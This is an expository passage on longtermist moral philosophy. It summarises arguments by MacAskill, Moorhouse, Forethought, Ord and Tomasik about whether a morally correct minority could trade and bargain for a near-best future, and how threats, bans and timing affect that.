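If value is additive across resources, a person who takes over a share d of them from others produces an average gain of d(r − p), where r is the chance that this person will use the resources well and p is the chance that the previous owners would have. Someone who is certain of their own view and thinks everyone else is wrong sets r at 1 and p at 0, so they see every star system they acquire as pure gain. But if they would be no more likely to use resources well once in power than the people they displaced, the average gain is zero, however large the share, and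 it becomes a loss if the struggle uses up resources.

MacAskill favours ways of gaining influence that work better for people who are right, such as public argument. He also favours institutions that distribute power and help people make wiser decisions together. On an additive view, persuading the owners of 1% of resources to use them well adds the same value as taking that 1% and using it equally well. MacAskill doesn't conclude that good people should avoid influence. The movements for the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and civil rights all spent decades building it.

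## Whether a minority that is right can bargain for a near-best future

Trade, like persuasion and force, can get resources to people who will use them well. An owner who sees little value in a distant galaxy may be willing to sell it. If enough owners sold, a small minority could fill most of the universe with what it rightly values, even if nobody else changed their mind about ethics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think bargaining by a minority that is right about ethics is the most likely way to get close to a near-best future. Whether it works depends mainly on what everyone else wants and whether bargaining gives people reasons to do harm.

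### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, but she gives only about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, and neither has changed the other's moral views.

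People can trade even when they hold opposite views on an issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would cancel out, and both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there instead.

A trade has to leave both parties better off, by their own moral views, than they would be without a deal. Sometimes no single option does this. For example, two people might each prefer working alone on their own project to helping with the other's, even though they would achieve much more together. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to choose which project to work on together, or that one could compensate the other with a donation.

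A trade may not make the world better, since both parties may be wrong. Ord thinks most trades would still help, because people's moral views probably cluster near the correct one. That is less reassuring if the correct view is fussy, since a use of resources that two nearly correct views both favour may still have little value. For trade to produce a near-best future, at least one trader usually has to be right.

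### Two near-best futures at once

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares such a person to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because most owners would rather have the money.

Suppose that most people think common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value, while a small group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians. The utilitarians would give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority would have little use for the galaxies they gave up. Both groups would get a future close to the best by their own standards.

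The smallest minority Forethought considers is one person in a million, or 10,000 agents in the illustrative civilization of ten billion. If all the agents divided every galaxy equally, each would own 20 star systems in the Milky Way and nearly a trillion elsewhere. The 10,000 could offer the others their combined 200,000 star systems in the Milky Way in exchange for everything outside it. If the others accepted, the minority's share of all resources would rise from a millionth to almost 100%.

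Every 50,000 people who traded away their claims to distant galaxies would receive only one local star system between them. People who saw no value in those galaxies would still gain from the trade, but people who valued them even slightly might refuse.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a similar division of resources between humans and digital minds that get far more wellbeing from the same amount. If humans received 0.01% and the digital minds received the rest, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible on a total utilitarian view. From an ordinary human perspective, the result might be more than 90% as good as if humans had everything, because 0.01% of such enormous wealth would still be vastly more than anyone has now.

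That division would not appeal to a side that expected to win everything anyway. Suppose the two sides would otherwise compete for all the resources, and humans value a 0.01% share 90% as much as having everything. Humans should accept the deal if their chance of winning is below 90% and refuse it if the chance is 99%. A very weak minority would therefore have to offer the majority more than 0.01%, unless the majority would be almost completely satisfied with that share.

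### What makes two views compatible

People can also exploit differences other than location. Some groups may want resources soon, so that people alive now can benefit, while others don't mind waiting. Some may want rocky planets to live on, while others may want beautiful regions to preserve. People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilization may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so cautious groups could exchange their claims to it for something more certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine this bargaining happening before widespread space settlement, when people would be trading claims to places they had not yet reached.

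Two groups can also use the same resources for a *hybrid good*, which serves both their views. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls two views *resource-compatible* if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) gives an example in which one group wants to preserve wild ecosystems and another wants to eliminate the suffering in them. Each has an even chance of taking control of the future and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from fighting. They could instead remove most of the suffering animals but keep the species that the first group cares about most. If each side values that compromise at 60, both do better than by fighting.

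The two sides' relative power still affects the terms of a deal. Tomasik also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the animal welfarists 20%. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect without a deal. In this example, the welfarists gain more from the deal than the ecologists do, but they still get only about 34% of what they want, while the ecologists get about 88%.

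Trade is easiest with people who want a fixed amount of something. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and would gain nothing from more galaxies. Her chance of winning the whole universe is tiny, but a compromise could give her everything she wants while taking almost nothing from others. She benefits in the same way as someone who buys insurance.

### When rivals also have linear values

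Bargaining achieves much less if everyone wants as many resources as they can get for incompatible purposes. Suppose a group that is right holds a share m of resources and its rivals hold the rest. Any star system the group gains is one its rivals lose, and both sides value it equally, so bargaining leaves the group with roughly m. If its rivals produce nothing of value, the future is worth about m times as much as the best possible one.

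Tomasik illustrates this with one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the first is twice as powerful, it is indifferent between a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything, so the agents have nothing to gain from a deal. They would if they needed different inputs. An agent that makes steel paperclips needs planets for their iron, while one that runs simulations of happy lives needs stars for their energy, so they could trade planets for stars.

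A hybrid good could also help, but only if it were very good on both views. As an illustration, suppose that a hybrid use of resources has value-efficiency c on each of two linear views, and that a star system which one side uses for its own ideal is worthless to the other. The minority could hand over its entire share m if the majority agreed to use some resources for the hybrid. Each unit of resources that the majority converts costs it 1 − c, so it can convert up to m/(1 − c) units without ending up worse off. The minority then achieves

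V = m × c/(1 − c),

as long as the civilization has that many units to convert. A hybrid with c at or below 0.5 gives the minority no reason to trade.

| Value-efficiency of the hybrid on both views (c) | Most that a minority with 1% of resources can achieve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.98 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

These figures are upper limits, since they give the minority all the gains from trade. Even so, to reach a mostly-great future, a minority with 1% of resources needs a hybrid that is just over 98% as good as the best use on each view. If value-efficiency has a fat tail, such a hybrid would be an extraordinary coincidence. Forethought, without using the formula, also considers large gains from trade between linear views possible in principle but unlikely.

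Groups with similar views may have the least to offer each other. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would compete for the same places of worship, and no single activity would count as worshipping both gods. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia. Similarly, two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best may have less to trade with each other than with someone who only wants to preserve the Earth.

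Some agents would rather gamble for all resources than divide them. Tomasik describes one for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting everything has an expected value of half the maximum. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. If they held most of the power, they might prefer a lottery for the whole universe, which would usually leave a minority that was right with nothing.

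### How many rivals there might be

The correct view's share therefore depends on how many other people would want distant galaxies. Today, hardly anyone wants anything on that scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. If that remained true, altruists could trade for most of the universe while giving up little in return, although they would still have to agree with one another.

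But Forethought expects many more people to value resources linearly in the future. Some may come to such views through long reflection with the help of AI. Others, once rich enough, might want to collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

Forethought's rough guess is that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. If all the altruists have roughly linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population has them.

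To infer from this how much trade might achieve, suppose that everyone starts with equal resources and that, as in Forethought's auction model, people with linear preferences buy nearly all the distant galaxies.

| Altruists in the whole population | Most that altruists could control after trade |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 200 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% |

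Trade multiplies the altruists' share by ten, but that is not enough to make a tiny minority decisive. The figures are also upper limits on what the correct view would get, because altruists may disagree. If they divided evenly among ten incompatible linear views, each view would get a tenth of the amount in the table. A mostly-great future would then be unattainable even if one person in 20 was an altruist.

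If one person in 100 to 200 is an altruist and all of them are right, people with the correct view control 5–10% of resources. This range matches MacAskill's best guess for the value of a surviving future, but Forethought doesn't derive one figure from the other and gives no value for N, so the match isn't evidence for the estimate. MacAskill's figure is also an average over many possibilities, including some in which most people converge on the correct view. A 5% chance of a perfect future would by itself add five percentage points to that average.

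MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* put the expected value of a surviving future below 1% of what it could be. Some arguments about convergence and compromise later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and examining them more closely lowered it slightly. He says partial convergence and trade are enough to keep the figure comfortably above 1%, at least if we set aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

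### How threats can undo the gains

That risk is a large exception, because bargaining gives people a reason to threaten harm. Suppose that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. If he agrees, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

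Technology that makes trade easier could also make threats a bigger problem. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, so that groups could trade without trusting each other. But groups could probably use the same technology to commit themselves to carrying out threats.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what would happen if 1% of all resources went into carrying out the worst possible threats. If bads weigh as much as goods, the future loses only two percentage points of value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because of the harm they do. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction.

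More generally, if a share t of resources goes into carrying out threats, everyone else makes perfect use of the rest, and each unit of harm counts w times as much as a unit of good, then V = 1 − t − wt.

| Weight of bads compared with goods (w) | Highest t for a mostly-great future | Highest t for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

On a view with a low ceiling and separate aggregation, the limit is far lower, since a single star system of misery halves the value of the future. Carrying out one small threat could then destroy more value than all the trades in the universe had added.

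Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People who are right about ethics may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion.

Laws already forbid many kinds of threat, and courts may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed under duress. But it is hard to state a general rule for what counts as a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. They haven't studied threats in depth, and they note that there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because drawing attention to it can make threats more likely.

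Ordinary moral trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought it did more harm than good. This reply is good when people lose little by refusing to pay, but weaker against someone like Alice, who has committed herself to doing harm if Bob refuses.

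### Which views could be satisfied through trade

Forethought uses these points to reach a conclusion about each type of moral view. In the table, "some threats" means that people spend a small but meaningful fraction of future resources on carrying out threats.

| Type of view | Chance of a mostly-great future with some threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Good |
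| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Good |
| Ceiling, separate aggregation | Unlikely | Good |
| No ceiling, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain | Poor, unless rival views are compatible |
| No ceiling, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Poor, unless rival views are compatible |

With threats, the future would probably be worth zero at most under separate aggregation, and less than that if bads have no lower limit.

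Preventing threats therefore matters most on views with a ceiling on value. On a linear view, preventing them would protect a minority from extortion, but the minority would still compete with rivals for the same galaxies.

The favourable verdicts in the last column also depend on there being little harm from other sources. Someone who enjoys cruelty may fill a star system with misery without demanding anything from anyone. Trade could prevent some of this harm. If most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and improving it is cheap, a minority that does care could pay them to improve it. But under separate aggregation with a low ceiling, the minority would need to reach a deal with almost everyone who might otherwise cause serious harm, including people who would refuse at any price.

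Because Forethought is uncertain which view is correct, it recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even at considerable sacrifice, since most of the views it considers are sensitive to them. It also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. If 0.01% is enough for a near-best future on such a view, setting it aside reduces the value of the future on a linear view by only one part in 10,000. How much this achieves depends on how we compare the value of a great future on a view that caps value with that of a great future on a view that doesn't.

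In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who could reasonably expect a great future by their own standards even if others controlled most of it. They might care only about their own part of the universe, as long as nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. Or they and other groups might each want things that the other side could grant without giving up much. Moorhouse considers these positions less secure than they first appear, though not hopeless.

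### When a majority bans what matters most

Even a minority that buys most of the universe may not be free to use it well. A majority could ban goods that it doesn't particularly value but that the minority values most. Forethought compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries. A minority of people value these drugs highly, and Forethought says the drugs arguably do little social harm.

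A ban on a single activity can remove most of the future's value if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. Suppose that a minority which is exactly right has bought 99% of all star systems, but the law forbids the best use of them, and the best legal use is only 5% as good. If the other 1% produces nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.05. The minority would have done better with only a tenth of the star systems and no limits on how it used them.

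The minority might be able to buy an exemption if the majority considered the forbidden activity merely pointless, but this would be much harder if the majority found it repugnant. Environmentalists who want to preserve the Earth can leave distant galaxies to utilitarians, unless they object to settling any planet. Tomasik notes that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value often makes them less willing to do so, although they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return.

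### When to make the bargain

The same negotiation can produce very different results depending on when it happens. Suppose two groups are equally likely to win control of everything. The first currently needs only 0.01% of all resources to be fully satisfied, and the second has linear values. Without a deal, each expects half of what it wants. If they agree to give the first group its 0.01%, the first gets everything it wants and the second gets 99.99% of what it wants.

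Now suppose they wait until the first group is so rich that its remaining desires are linear too. Every further galaxy then matters equally to both groups, and neither can get more than half of what it still wants unless the other gets less than half. Forethought makes this point about Nash bargaining, and it gives a linear minority a strong reason to negotiate before its potential trading partners start competing with it for the same resources.

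Another advantage of bargaining early is that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people might agree to a fair process that they would reject once they knew whom it favoured. But the same ignorance may also lead them to trade away what they will later care about most. An early agreement about how to divide resources and make decisions would carry less of this risk than one that fixed how people must use each galaxy.

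A minority that expects to grow has a reason to wait before making a deal. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering may become much larger, so it shouldn't settle too early for small concessions. He compares such movements to the founders of a young company deciding whether to sell it. Founders who wait can lose out, as Groupon's did after it turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. Two years later, its market value was lower than the offer.

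Bargaining would be much slower after settlement. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Even if representatives travelled as signals at the speed of light, those from the most distant regions would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to get back. Inspectors could check whether distant galaxies were keeping their promises, but those galaxies might destroy the inspectors. Tomasik therefore expects that dividing up the universe would be easiest before the first probes leave. The groups could each take separate regions, or they could send the same agreed mixture of projects everywhere, which would leave no reason to grab extra territory.

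Either arrangement would have to last for billions of years. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers making a division last harder than finding one that both sides like, since the stronger side might later take everything. The paper suggests creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the agreement.

Better contracts also wouldn't solve a problem Ord raises, which is that people can't prove what they would have done without a deal. Paul can prove that he has stopped eating meat, but not that he would have continued otherwise. Similarly, people might claim to have plans for distant galaxies so that they could demand more in return for giving them up. Ord thinks contract law can do little about this, and that the problem is smallest between people who know each other well.

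A minority's bargaining power also depends on what it would get if the talks failed. People who want to fill galaxies with happy lives could keep up with people who care only about expanding by sending out equally fast probes and waiting to create happy lives until no more territory was available. The instructions for creating those lives would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. If the two groups started out equal and neither could conquer the other, each would end up with about half of the reachable galaxies. On a linear view, that would be just enough for a mostly-great future even if the other half went to waste.
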